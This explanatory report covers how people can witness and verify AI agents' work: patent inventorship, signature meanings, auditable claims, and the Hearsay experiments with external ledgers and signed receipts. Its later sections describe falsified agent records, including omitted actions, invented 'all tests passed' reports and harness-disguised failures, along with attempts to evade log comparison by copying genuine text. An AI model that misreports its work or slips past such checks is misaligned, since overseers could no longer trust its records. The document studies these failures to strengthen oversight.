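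A research notebook is weak evidence of commercial use, since a company may describe a process and never sell anything made with it. The shift supervisor who ran the process, or an employee who shipped the product, can give better evidence. Someone who countersigns a production record during the run can attest that the factory followed those steps on that day, even without knowing whether the process was new. Such evidence matters most to companies that keep a manufacturing process secret instead of patenting it, because they may have no publication that shows what they were doing.

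### Notebook policies today

The National Cancer Institute, Oregon State University and the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez still ask for witnesses in their notebook guides. Mayagüez has a separate statement for experiments, which suits the remaining disputes best because it records what the witness saw.

A laboratory can reasonably keep having notebook pages witnessed, since nobody knows in advance which page will end up in a dispute. But any one signature is much less likely to decide who gets a patent than it was before 2013. A laboratory with limited time would do better to have witnesses at important experiments and meetings with outside partners than to collect signatures on every page.

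### Who conceived an invention made with AI

AI has created a new reason to keep evidence of conception. The Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor. A patent owner whose staff worked with an agent may therefore have to show that a person, not the agent, conceived the invention.

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells examiners to apply the usual test of conception whether or not the inventor used AI. The inventor must have known every element of the claimed invention, and a general goal or research plan is not enough. The USPTO treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and databases, that may "provide services and generate ideas" without becoming inventors.

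The notice replaced guidance from February 2024, which used the *Pannu* factors to judge a person's contribution alongside an AI system's. USPTO now applies those factors only to disputes between people, since an AI system cannot be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration, not a change in the law, and expect examiners to interpret the same court decisions more flexibly.

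The guidance remained in place in 2026, and USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* still listed it in April, but it does not bind the courts. In November, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, reported that judges had not yet taken a position on USPTO's approach.

Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing* describes an automated laboratory that proposes and runs its own experiments until it finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times as active. A scientist only started the run and read the result. No person conceived the mutation, so the law firm concludes that there may be no inventor to name and no valid patent. A witness could truthfully confirm everything the scientist did, but that would not show that a person conceived the mutation.

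Most work with agents falls between that case and one in which the person supplies the whole idea. McDonald Hopkins says the most significant open question is whether someone who recognizes, selects or refines an AI system's output has done enough to invent the result. The firm describes the test as substantial contribution, but USPTO asks whether the person conceived the invention. A witness who testifies only that an engineer worked hard with an agent for three weeks has not addressed conception.

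### What a witness could attest in a mixed record

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a mechanism that stops a post from rotating during installation. The agent proposes six designs. She rejects five and keeps one that has a slotted sleeve and a round pin. She tells the agent to replace the pin with a tapered key, because the pin would shear under load. Her company then seeks a patent on the combination of sleeve, slot and tapered key.

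The engineer's first message proves little, because IPWatchdog uses a very similar prompt as an example of a research goal, which is not a conception however exact its timestamp. A reader can go through the record and find where each claimed element first appears. Here the sleeve and slot first appear in the agent's output, and the tapered key in a message from the engineer. The reader can attest to that order and to the recorded times, but not to the key being her own idea, since she might have got it from a colleague or from another AI system whose record the reader never saw.

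A witness who talked to her could add much more. If she had sketched the sleeve and slot for a colleague the day before she opened the agent, the colleague could testify that she already had those elements, even though the record makes them look like the agent's. If she explained to a colleague that afternoon why the sixth design worked and the other five did not, the colleague could confirm that she understood the solution. IPWatchdog argues that an engineer who can explain this has in substance described the invention as precisely as the law requires.

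That argument is not settled. Understanding a design after seeing it is different from thinking of it, and a human who had supplied the sleeve and slot might have been a co-inventor under the *Pannu* factors. The guidance allows a person to use ideas from a tool but still requires that person to have conceived the invention. It does not explain how to tell the two apart when the tool supplied most of the design. The witness should leave that question to the lawyers and attest only to what the engineer said and when.

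The same caution applies to an example in Nixon Peabody's alert. According to 商傳媒, the firm advises inventors to keep prompts specific enough to show that the AI only carried out human instructions. For example, an inventor might give the AI genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tell it to find genes that meet stated conditions. An inventor who only asked for possible treatments would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. But even the inventor who writes the specific prompt doesn't know which genes the AI will find. If the patent claims those genes, a witness to the prompt has seen a well-designed search, which may not be a conception.

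Sterne Kessler recommends that scientists write a conception report before they use AI, covering the problem, the closest known product and the limits they have set for the AI. They then describe how they used the AI in a separate work report, and explain on a disclosure form which results they rejected and why. IPWatchdog similarly recommends that the inventor write a dated statement describing the solution and candidly disclosing what the AI contributed. Neither asks for a witness's signature, which seems an oversight, because an inventor's own report has the same weakness as an unwitnessed notebook. A colleague could sign the conception report before the first prompt, while there is no agent output to cause confusion. If the report contains only a goal, though, the signature will prove only that the goal existed.

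### Whether an AI log can corroborate an inventor

No US court or Patent Office decision appears to have accepted an AI system's log to corroborate an inventor's account. Sterne Kessler believes that a complete log can corroborate a scientist's conception, while IPWatchdog would treat prompts and outputs as supporting context, not proof. These are lawyers' opinions. What follows is an inference from the rule that corroboration must not come from the inventor, and a court could disagree.

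An inventor's prompts, like notebook entries, are the inventor's own statements. But if an outside provider received and dated them, its log resembles AOL's. A prompt that describes every element of the invention could show that the inventor was able to describe it by the logged date. As in *Selner*, the party relying on the log would be in a much stronger position if nobody disputed that it was genuine.

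The agent's replies are harder to use. If the agent repeats or elaborates what the inventor typed, it is in much the same position as the consultant in *Reese v. Hurst*, who knew only what the chemist had told him. If the agent adds an essential element that the inventor had not mentioned, the reply is independent of the inventor but suggests that the idea came from the agent. A closing summary that credits the user with the invention adds nothing, since it is based only on the conversation. Tool outputs may be better evidence that a test took place, but a successful test does not show who thought of what was tested.

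Lawyers also give companies conflicting advice about how much of the log to keep, so any choice carries risk. Sterne Kessler warns that an opponent could use a detailed prompt log against the inventor, and suggests keeping some data but perhaps not all. McDonald Hopkins recommends storing complete session data in a form that reveals tampering, for the life of the patent and beyond, and expects opponents to recover deleted prompts anyway. A selective log is worse for a witness, who cannot tell whether the agent suggested the idea the inventor claims in one of the missing messages.

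Deleting a log may not remove every copy. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* recounts. A judge later upheld an order to hand over about 20 million of them with users' identities removed. Anonymous logs would not identify an inventor, but the case shows that a provider can hold a copy outside the inventor's control. An identical log that exists only on the inventor's computer lacks that independence.

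## Deciding what statement the witness will sign

If a witness signs "reviewed" under an agent's work, the statement is almost impossible to prove false, because the word covers anything from a ten-second glance at the final report to a day spent repeating the work. Anyone setting up a countersignature should first replace "reviewed" with a statement that could be false. A careful witness then has grounds to refuse to sign if it is false, and people who rely on the signature can see what it covers.

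### Six statements a witness could sign

One or more of these statements will usually cover what a witness knows about an agent's run:

| Statement | What the witness must have done | What the signature supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record existed at this time | Held a copy of the record and noted the time | The record is at least that old | Whether its contents are true, and when the work took place |
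| I observed the work | Watched the named steps as they happened, and known enough to recognize them | Those steps took place | Steps out of the witness's sight, and whether the results are right |
| I read and understood the record | Read the named parts, with enough knowledge of the field to follow them | Those parts made sense to a competent reader on that date | Whether the events happened, and what the unread parts contain |
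| The report agrees with the record | Compared each claim in the report with the log entries and files beneath it | The report does not misstate the record | Whether the record is complete and accurate, and whether the work succeeded |
| I repeated these steps and got these results | Carried out the named steps again from named inputs | Those steps produce those results | Whether the inputs and method were right, and every step the witness did not repeat |
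| I authorize this action | Seen the exact action before it ran, and had the authority to allow it | The agent had permission for that action | Whether the action happened as approved, and whether it was wise |

The affidavits in *Hahn v. Wong* were evidence only that the pages existed by a certain date, although the witnesses had signed a stronger statement on the pages themselves.

A person who signs that they observed an agent's work should also state what they watched. Terminal output comes from the harness, so someone who watched it has only read the record as it was produced. Someone who watched the coating machine run has evidence that does not depend on the harness.

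A witness's statement that they "understood" a record is difficult to check, because only the witness knows whether it is true. A company could ask the witness to add a sentence explaining the result and how the agent reached it. A wrong explanation would reveal a misunderstanding, while a correct one would be some evidence of understanding, though the witness might have copied it from the report.

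A witness should sign every statement that applies and no others, because one statement rarely implies another. For example, an engineer can rerun a script without reading any of the agent's messages, and a manager can authorize a payment without seeing the agent make it.

### Signature meanings in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers already have to keep some of these meanings apart. The US rule in eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These details must also appear in any version that people read, on screen or in print.

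In a drug-testing laboratory, the person who performs a test signs or initials the record and dates the test. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a second person then signs to show that they have reviewed the original records "for accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards". eCFR's *Production record review* separately requires the company's quality control unit to review and approve production records.

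The rule for the second person is much better than a bare "reviewed". It requires that person to examine the original records, not just a summary. For an agent's run, the equivalent would be the tool outputs and data files behind the final report. The rule also specifies three things to look for, of which completeness is the hardest to judge by reading, because an omitted test doesn't appear in the record. The reviewer needs something to compare the record with, such as the instrument's own log or a count of the samples that arrived.

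A one-word meaning can still be too vague. BioPharm International printed a question from a company that often had up to ten reviewers sign a document. The company listed their names and titles, but an auditor objected that it had not defined what each reviewer was responsible for reviewing. According to the published answer, the regulations give little detail on this point. Without defined responsibilities, each reviewer could easily assume that someone else had checked the numbers.

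The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also considered whether a machine could replace the second person. When it changed its rules to allow automated checks in manufacturing, it received three comments requesting the same change for laboratory data. According to R&D World, the agency refused, reasoning that a person typically starts an automated test and makes sure the equipment works properly, so a laboratory still needs someone else to review the records. That reasoning depends on a person overseeing the test. If an agent chooses the test, starts it and writes up the result, the laboratory may have a reviewer but nobody overseeing the test, and a countersignature would not make up for that.

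European regulators are revising their rules on signatures. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered drafts of three documents on good manufacturing practice: Chapter 4 on documentation, Annex 11 on computer systems and a new Annex 22 on AI. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency wrote them with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates coordinate their standards.

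PIC/S's draft *Chapter 4* repeats the four American examples of what a signature can mean. It adds that the signer's role and qualifications must fit that meaning, so a company could not have someone who knows no statistics sign as a statistical reviewer. The manufacturer also remains accountable for the integrity of records that AI produces. PIC/S's draft Annex 11 would have software prompt signers for the meaning of their signature, where applicable, and display it with their name and the time.

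These drafts indicate where the rules are going, but manufacturers do not yet have to follow them. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in April that regulators had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22 but were still working through about 2,900 on Annex 11. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

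### What makes a claim about an agent checkable

The stated meaning of a signature shows what kind of check the signer made, but the signer also needs to know which records could prove the statement right or wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works out which records are needed for claims companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but, as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

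Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy the agent had to follow, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The idea comes from professional auditing, where an auditor checks before accepting a job whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence is available. The statement "Our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs contain, because it gives no criteria for "safe."

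An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

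Some policies are hard to check even with complete records. An auditor can compare an email's recipient with a list of permitted addresses, but whether the email follows a rule to disclose "no identifying information" depends on what its text means, and Zhao does not expect log fields to settle that.

### The March emails

Zhao applies the method to a firm whose agent summarizes the documents in one folder and emails them. The case is a teaching example with invented records, so it shows how the method works but not how often real auditors would reach the right answer.

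The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. For each such email, the policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

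This claim is easier to check and narrower. The firm could comply with it while its agent sent anyone unapproved emails without attachments, so a customer who cares about those emails needs a different claim.

Three systems write the relevant records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs every external delivery. The auditor finds the following:

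- The agent's configuration lets it email any address and includes an approval step. This does not show what the agent sent in March, so on this evidence alone the claim is undecidable.
- On March 4, the server logged a user named Alvarez approving a grant at 10:02:11. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. This email complied.
- On March 6, Alvarez's account confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, and the email went to an outside press address. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for it. This email broke the policy.
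- For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The email is undecidable, because the missing log might have contained a grant.
- The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent might have sent the fourth without logging it, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account. This email is also undecidable.

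The March 6 email is enough to contradict the claim, whatever the firm discovers about the others.

The verdict depends on the difference between a click and a grant. The agent's own software recorded the click, so the firm's only evidence of it comes from the system being audited. A grant comes from a separate server and fixes the action's arguments, here the recipient and the file. An auditor can compare those with what the gateway delivered. If the agent had swapped the attachment after the approval, the hashes would not match. Under a draft internet standard for agent identity, which Zhao quotes, clicks in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

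The firm could fairly object that Alvarez may have read the email and meant to send it. If so, a person did approve it, and the firm's original sentence is true of that email even though the rewritten claim is false. The verdict shows only that the agent acted without the kind of approval the policy required, so a witness should not use it to allege that nobody approved the email.

The records for the compliant email of March 4 show that Alvarez's account approved a particular file for a particular recipient. Even these records do not show whether Alvarez opened the file, knew who the recipient was or clicked out of habit. Zhao's view is that none of these records can establish what an approver understood or who bears legal responsibility. A box for the approver's reasons would help a little, but people can write a sensible reason for approving something they have not read.

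### Why some records can never support a claim

Zhao also proves that certain kinds of evidence cannot be enough to support a claim. Suppose an agent sends three emails in March, but only two have grants, and it leaves the third out of its log. If it had sent only the two emails with grants, its log would be identical. An auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both cases, but the claim is false in the first and true in the second. "Supported" would be wrong in the first case and "contradicted" in the second, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong has to answer "undecidable".

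This argument leads to three conditions for supporting a claim. The first is coverage, which means the auditor needs evidence that would reveal any action the agent left out. A second writer, such as a gateway that every email must pass through, can provide that evidence.

The second condition is authorization. If the policy requires a person to approve each action and its arguments, someone other than the agent must have recorded that approval. Otherwise the agent's log could show approvals that nobody gave.

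The third condition is that the log is complete. The auditor must check this separately from whether anyone has altered the log. In the example, a signature on the log would be valid in both months, because the missing email was never recorded in it.

The proofs assume that second writers are always accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Real systems are less reliable. A record that is too weak under these assumptions is still too weak without them, because allowing for more kinds of error gives the auditor more ways to be wrong. Contradictions also become less certain. For example, the gateway identifies only a shared account, so the auditor relies on the agent's own log to conclude that the agent, and not a person, sent the March 6 email.

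A witness can complete any statement in the table with the same four elements. For example, a witness who signs "The report agrees with the record" should specify which run and claims they checked, which files they compared the claims with, who wrote those files, and how much difference they counted as agreement. The form should also let the witness answer "I could not tell" and name what was missing. If the only choices are to sign or to hold up the work, a busy witness has a strong incentive to sign.

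### Approving single actions or a batch

People disagree about whether a person should authorize each of an agent's actions separately or approve them in groups. Zhao favors approving a defined batch. Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for one recipient, and the person approves the list once. Zhao argues that constant requests may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, and that an auditor can still check each email against the list.

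The second part of that argument does not favor batches over single approvals. An auditor could check a separate grant for each email just as easily if the approvals went through the authorization server. Zhao compares batches approved on the server with single actions confirmed in the agent's chat window, so both the number of actions per approval and the place of approval change. The remaining worry, automation bias, is plausible, but Zhao does not measure it.

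Single approvals have advantages too. The approver sees each action shortly before it happens, when they may know something they did not know in the morning. A careless approval also lets through only one bad email instead of fifty.

But checking items one at a time can hide a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations (departures from its manufacturing procedures). The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the company later sorted several months of ratings by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as low or medium risk. Some of them should have been rated high. The developers had trained the model on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and gave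 a lower rating when they were absent.

Bhandari's case is good evidence for reviewing many results together, but weaker evidence for approving actions in batches. A reviewer might have seen nothing odd in a single day's batch from the packaging site. The company found the error by comparing sites over several months, which it could have done whether actions were approved in batches or one at a time.

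The European drafts do not settle the question. Annex 22 would sometimes require a person to review every output of an AI model, depending on how critical the use is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model. In the draft of Annex 11, PIC/S warns that reviewing every audit trail entry may not be effective and recommends concentrating on the riskiest changes.

A company should generally require a separate approval for an action that it cannot undo or that is unlike the agent's usual work. Batch approval makes more sense for many similar actions that the approver can see listed in full. Permission to "email our lawyers as needed this week" is not a batch approval, because the approver does not know what the agent will send. If the agent writes the documents during the run, nobody can compute their hashes until it has finished writing them, so the approver has to sign after that and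 before the agent sends them.

An approver should also record how much of a batch they examined. "I authorize these 40 emails, of which I opened six" gives the agent the same permission as "approved", but nobody will later assume the approver read all 40.

### Rewriting a vague sign-off

Suppose an agent analyzes a fertilizer trial on 240 plots of wheat. It reports that it excluded six flooded plots and that the treated plots yielded 5.41 tonnes per hectare and the untreated plots 5.00, a difference of 8.2%. A colleague signs the report with the words "Reviewed the agent's analysis. Looks correct."

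That sign-off does not show whether she opened the data. If the result later proves wrong, nobody can tell whether she made a mistake or never looked at the part that failed. A precise version might read:

> I read the final report and the analysis script from run 417, but not the rest of the record. I compared all eleven numbers in the report with the script's output file, and they agree. On November 12, 2026, I ran the script again on yield data I downloaded from the field station's server, not from the agent's folder. I got 5.41 and 5.00 tonnes per hectare, as reported. Version 2 of the trial protocol excludes plots that were under water for more than 48 hours. The station's flood log lists five of the six excluded plots. I found no reason for excluding plot 88. When I include it, the difference in yield is 8.0%. I did not check the yields against the original field sheets or assess whether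 the statistical method suits this trial. I am not authorizing publication.

The colleague has now signed a statement that she read two named parts of the record, that the report agrees with the output file, and that she repeated the analysis. Someone else can test each claim by opening the same files or running the same script. She has also named the protocol and its version, so a reader can see why five of the exclusions were acceptable.

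Excluding plot 88 barely changes the result, and the agent may have had a good reason to do it, possibly one given in the messages she did not read. But the person deciding whether to publish can now ask why the plot was excluded, and knows that a statistician still needs to look at the method.

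## Choosing a witness who has independent knowledge of the work

The colleague who checked the wheat trial downloaded the yield data from the field station's server, not from the agent's folder. If the agent had changed its own copy, her rerun would probably have given a different result. A witness who used the copy in the folder could have been just as careful and still missed the change.

Whoever sets up a countersignature has to decide how the witness will know about the work. The witness can take part in it, read the record afterwards, or keep a separate account while the work is happening. With notebooks, the witness who took part was usually a technician or a laboratory partner. With an agent, it is the harness, which handles every message and tool call but also writes the record that needs corroboration.

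Dai and colleagues tested all three positions in *Hearsay*. They named the study after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did, and they consider a record that only the harness wrote to be that kind of account.

### Records that only the harness writes

The team first examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, most of them for programming, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, to see whether each one keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that runs the agent. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. It found no such record in any of the frameworks. Three keep an append-only log that the framework writes itself, and the other thirteen don't keep even that.

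A model from another company repeated the audit and also found none, but no person rechecked those verdicts. The audit left out products whose code is not public, such as Claude Code. An organization can put its own recorder around any of these frameworks, so the result applies only to what they provide by default.

A developer could easily add a seal, such as a hash chain, in which each entry carries a code computed from the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it made up a closing report from the model that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The seal verified on all 28 records, because it shows only that nobody has changed a record since the harness wrote it.

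A harness can also sign a receipt for each tool call, as in Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). The model does not have the signing key, so if its answer refers to a search that never took place, that search will have no valid receipt. Receipts help detect invented tool calls, but they don't protect against a harness that is faulty or built to deceive, because it can sign a receipt for anything.

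Records can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, or added a setting that SWE-agent does not allow, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for another, but saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked calls that the model had made, and 37 of the 412 calls were missing in total.

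SWE-agent refused nearly all of the calls missing from its records, so a reader who wants to know what the agent did may lose little. But the gap matters to someone who wants to know what the agent tried to do, especially if a refused call would have deleted something. Of 365 unaltered records, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Each one looked complete, and the team noticed the gaps only because it had kept a second account outside the harness.

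### What readers noticed

The team had five harnesses work on fourteen software repairs to find out how much a reader can learn from a record. Eight of the tasks recreated failures from real production incidents with made-up data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a seven-minute limit. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 runs on three of the harnesses used GPT-5.5.

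Each reader received one record and two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end. The readers were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and volunteers the researchers knew.

The records helped readers identify what had been wrong with the software. On the first 140 runs, Claude named the fault in 91%, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%. Five people read one record for each task, and their majority answer was right for 11 of the 14 tasks. However, Claude could name the fault in 64% of runs from the two outside items alone, so some of this success did not depend on the record.

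The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote every passage they relied on and label it as corroborated if it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A program then located each passage and identified who wrote it. Claude labeled 87% of its citations as corroborated, but the program counted only 69%. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini 96% and 41%.

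Even the program's count was generous, because it accepted tool output that the harness had copied into the record. Only 16% to 22% of the models' citations led to something written outside the harness. That share was low partly because the experiment gave readers only two such items to cite, but this does not explain the overrating. Anyone who uses a model to read a record should ask for the passages behind its answer and check who wrote each one.

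Next, the team tested whether readers would notice an altered record. They copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, changing one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or adding an event that never happened. At first the script that made the changes left clumsy traces, such as token counts that no longer added up, and Claude could pick the altered copy from a pair 84% of the time. After five rounds of repairs, Claude's accuracy fell to 57.5%, which was not reliably better than guessing, although DeepSeek still reached 61%.

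The readers then judged one copy at a time, without seeing its twin. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided the human verdict.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Claude was best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught most of them but also flagged two in five clean records. The human panel missed nearly two-thirds of the alterations. A colleague who knew the project might do better than volunteers reading about unfamiliar code, though none of the readers found bigger changes easier to spot.

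The wording of the question also mattered. The team gave Claude and DeepSeek the false aider records and asked directly whether each was a faithful account of the run. Claude flagged all 14 records with the invented closing report because they contained no test output to support it. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14, but it also flagged 11 of 14 honest records. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented report all 14 times as the agent's own statement.

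Neither model could reliably detect a missing reply. Claude flagged as suspicious 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 honest records. Newer models may read more carefully, but Zhao's coverage condition applies to even the best models, because an honest run could have produced exactly the same record.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer where the agent works. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at each point. One sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. The other logs every program that starts, every file that changes, and each program's exit code, which reports success or failure. Together they write a ledger separate from the harness's record.

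A program then compares the two accounts entry by entry. The harness left out any reply that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or changed any message that appears only in the record. Some differences are legitimate, such as an error notice written by the harness, so each format needs a short list of exemptions.

The team used a program for this because readers gained little from the ledger. When given the ledger, the models named the fault about as often as before, and most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. The ledger is evidence that the agent wrote those words, but not that they are true. The team did not ask readers to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a patient person with both accounts might be able to find them.

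The comparison caught all 28 of the false aider records that had passed the seal. The most convincing test used the GPT-5.5 runs, because the team had fixed every rule and exemption beforehand. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly flag any of the 84 clean records. It also found real gaps in 15 of the 19 SWE-agent records that lacked tool calls. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the team compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different tasks, and the program flagged every one.

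An earlier test on DeepSeek's runs found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms are harder to assess. With the exemptions the team had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most were harmless cases where the run ended before the last tool output went back to the model. After the team added exemptions, the program flagged only one. A rule that someone adjusts after seeing the records will fit them well, so the zero out of 84 deserves more trust. A company that tries this on a new record format can expect some false alarms at first.

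The team later ran the two remaining harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same fixed rules. The program found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms on clean records.

The researchers also gave DeepSeek the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would escape notice. The program caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. It missed all 35 that copied genuine text from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the text appeared in the ledger. A genuine report of passing tests could mislead a reader if someone copied it to a later point in the run. The team tightened the rule on repeated text, and the new version caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

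The ledger added roughly a millisecond to each model call. As the team stored it, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### What the ledger missed

A ledger of model traffic can contain false information if the harness gives the model false information. To test this, the team modified a harness to replace each failing test result with a passing one before the model or the record received it. The ledger then contained the false result, because the harness had sent it to the model.

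The recorder on the computer exposed the change because it had logged the test program's exit code, which still indicated failure. A test failed in 11 of the 14 runs with the modified harness, which disguised failures. The exit codes revealed all 11 and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

The agent repaired the software in 12 of the 14 runs despite receiving false test results. In the other two, Claude correctly judged from the record alone that the fault remained. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly judged both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few to give a rate, but they show why a witness needs to know how the second account was produced, since two accounts that agree are not independent if both repeat what the harness sent.

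A test program normally returns a failing exit code when a test fails, but an analysis script that averages the wrong column will usually return a successful one. The ledger keeps each program's exit code and whatever the harness passed to the model, but no separate copy of what the program printed. The last output of a run never goes back to the model, and in the GPT-5.5 test, one of the two alterations that the checking program missed changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that output. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, so a false entry in those prompts would go unnoticed.

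The experiments involved short programming tasks on computers that the researchers controlled. In a laboratory, the same ledger would show that the agent had started the program that runs a coating machine, but not what the machine did next. To find that out, the witness needs the machine's own log or someone who was in the room.

A second record is independent only if the harness cannot write to it. In the team's early runs, both recorders used the same database account, and the harness had its login details. None of the harnesses used them, but one could have added entries in the outside recorder's name. Medichem's notebooks had a similar weakness, since people there sometimes wrote in each other's. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each recorder its own database account and blocked every network connection from the harness except the one through the recorder.

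The operator, meaning the organization that runs the agent and the ledger, could still rewrite both accounts to match. The model provider may hold a copy of the model calls that the operator cannot change. In the GPT-5.5 test, the team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses the team tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, though all of those matched too. An operator who wants to use this check should find out in advance which calls the provider stores, and for how long.

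### Receipts signed by the services an agent calls

The service at the other end of an agent's request also knows what it received. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service should sign a receipt for it, and describes a protocol called Sello for doing so:

1. The agent carries an authorization token, a signed pass that lets it act for its owner. The token includes the owner's public encryption key, and the signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
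2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service, and the service checks the signature.
3. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
4. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
5. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with the service's own key.
6. The service sends the receipt to a public log, which returns proof that it has added the entry.
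7. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

Suppose an agent's record lists an order for 5 grams of a reagent, but the agent ordered 50. When the owner hashes the recorded order, the result does not match the supplier's receipt. The agent and its operator cannot forge a matching receipt because they do not have the supplier's key. The receipt shows the true quantity only if the supplier included it; otherwise, the owner has to ask.

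Figuera compares the idea to Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' iPhones report the location of a lost item to its owner. There is less evidence for Sello than for the ledger. Figuera found that the encryption and signing took under half a millisecond on a laptop with a simulated log, but did not test how many false records the receipts would expose.

An agent that cleans a data file on its own computer calls no service and so produces no receipt. An owner who sees an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or did everything locally. This is a serious gap for research, where many decisions that change a result, such as which plots to exclude, happen inside a script. Figuera suggests having certain services issue receipts at regular intervals so that the owner would notice a missing one, but has not built this, and an operator might be able to block the receipts.

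The protocol also assumes that at least one service involved is honest. A supplier that conspires with the operator can sign a receipt for an order that never happened. If the order should also have involved a bank and a courier, the lack of receipts from them would be suspicious but not conclusive. A log could also return only ten of the owner's twenty receipts, all valid, with no sign that the others exist.

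The biggest practical problem is that services have little reason to take part. In May 2026 Figuera put adoption at zero and expected it to stay there without regulation or commercial pressure.

Payments may supply some of that pressure. Programs can use x402 to pay for individual web requests, and its *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an extension in which the seller signs its price and terms, then signs a receipt after payment. The documentation suggests sellers will want to do this because receipts help with disputes and let customers prove their reviews come from real purchases. AP2, another system for purchases by agents, also includes receipts for checkout and payment in its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

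An x402 receipt is less useful than Sello's for checking an agent's record. It lists the web address, the payer, the payment network and the time, but not a hash of what the seller delivered. It also goes to the buyer's software instead of a public log. If that software is the agent's harness, the harness could discard the receipt.

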